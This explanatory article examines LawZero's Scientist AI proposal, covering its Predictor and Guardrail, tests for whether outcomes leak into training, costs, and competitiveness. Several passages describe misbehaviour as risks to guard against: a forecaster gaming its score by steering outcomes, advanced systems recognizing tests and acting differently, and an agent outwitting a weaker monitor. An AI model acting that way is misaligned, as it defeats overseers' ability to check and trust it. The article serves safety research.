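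A neutral-sounding rule can also lead to a bad choice. In the intensive care unit, where no single forecast comes true, a Scaffold that released the forecast closest to the risk that would result from releasing it would report exactly 70%, and the patient would get no extra care. The Guardrail wouldn't block this if withholding the forecast also meant no extra care, because it measures harm relative to withholding. It would be far better to report both risks, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and let the doctors decide. An audit therefore has to examine the criteria's effects in particular cases as well as their wording.

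Withholding an answer also has effects. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. For example, if customers expect a forecast about their bank every morning, a missing forecast might start a bank run.

*AI Safety* describes intermediate options, such as asking for more checks or a person's approval. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares these estimates with preset thresholds.

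### Detecting a breach

A direct test is to train twice, once with the suspected channel of influence and once without it. For a design with frozen data, a tester can alter the records of what happened after release and then repeat the training run with the same frozen data and random seed. If the computation is exactly repeatable, any difference between the two networks reveals a path from outcomes to training. The test requires a second full training run, which takes little compute for a small model but much more for a large one.

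A system that learns from new data will change once the channel is open, so the tester has to look at how it changes. The concert forecaster's prediction moves from 0.3 to 0.6 if it only fits the data, and to 0.82 if it maximizes its log score. The share of concerts that sell out is then 60% in the first case and 71% in the second, and after 100 concerts that gap would be more than twice the standard error.

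Neither test covers decisions that people make outside the program, such as choosing a network design because of last year's profits. To find feedback that enters this way, an auditor can list every decision that shapes the next Predictor and trace what information the decision-maker had. *AI Safety* recommends keeping records of signals, decisions, interventions and outcomes for audits. Those records would need to be kept from the training team, because they contain the information that training must not use.

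Behavior alone can't show that training was independent of consequences. Suppose two newspapers both print a forecast of 0.6, but one calculated the fixed point while the other tried several figures and kept the most profitable. A reader couldn't tell from the forecasts which newspaper used which method. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

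Bengio and colleagues also suggest examining the training process by comparing networks with similar losses and checking whether their gradients, or other features that affect training, predict which ones fail a stand-in test for danger. If they do, training may be accidentally making dangerous networks more common. The paper reports no results from this check.

### What the restrictions cost

A frozen model goes out of date, and according to Bengio, Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new observations. A user can include recent information in a question, but only a limited amount. Bengio hopes to use ideas from research on continual learning, which aims to let models learn from new information as it arrives, though this would make the boundary between training runs less clear.

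The restrictions also rule out rewarding real-world success, which is how developers train many current agents. The system can still learn from some results, such as whether a program runs or a proof passes a checker, because these don't depend on how people react to the answer. Bengio says the system could also learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. The restrictions are probably most limiting for tasks such as selling or negotiating, where success depends on other people's reactions.

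Monitoring also adds to the cost of computing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, estimated that using Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would double that cost, and Bengio called this roughly right. Bengio thinks a monitor could be smaller because it specializes in predicting harm, but he also warned that an agent could outwit a less capable monitor. The possible savings are therefore unclear.

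The mathematical guarantees also require training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing language model is much cheaper but does not provide them. Bengio expects a fine-tuned model would "probably" be fine anyway, and hopes to show in experiments that its honesty improves with more fine-tuning.

### What existed by late 2026

LawZero's published case was still theoretical. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and LawZero had not reported comparing a trained Scientist AI with an ordinary model. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, the Canadian outlet Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

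Bengio described two planned experiments. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models with the same size and training data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and track deception and ability as training continued.

Any ability that a model loses through Scientist AI training may be hard to measure. LawZero found that most of the open-weight models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training could therefore reflect the loss of that close fit rather than a loss of ability.

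### Could it compete?

A longstanding objection to oracles is that a system that can't act can't run experiments, so it will learn less than one that can. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reveal, and a separate agent can then choose which to run. For the town that is either dry or wet, the forecaster's uncertainty is about 0.95 bits, and observing one more day of weather would remove 0.07 bits on average. The Predictor can make this calculation without preferring any experiment, and the Guardrail can reject dangerous ones. This answers the objection in principle, but no one has yet tested whether the combination would learn as fast as an agent trained directly on its own experience.

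Wiblin also wondered whether a model trained to judge statements would be bad at practical tasks, such as using a website, or would answer "I don't know" to most questions outside mathematics and science. For practical tasks, Bengio pointed to training on records of agents' actions. As for the "I don't know" answers, he said that the model would give a probability far from 0 and 1 when it lacked evidence, and that people should want this for serious safety questions. Customers may still prefer a product that gives firm answers.

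Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal relationships that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin was skeptical, since AI companies would presumably invest more in the approach if they thought it worked better. Bengio answered that the mathematics was not yet public and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The paper came out that summer, so competition is now the main explanation for why companies don't invest more. That explanation may well be true, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would perform better. The planned comparison between models of equal size would test that directly.
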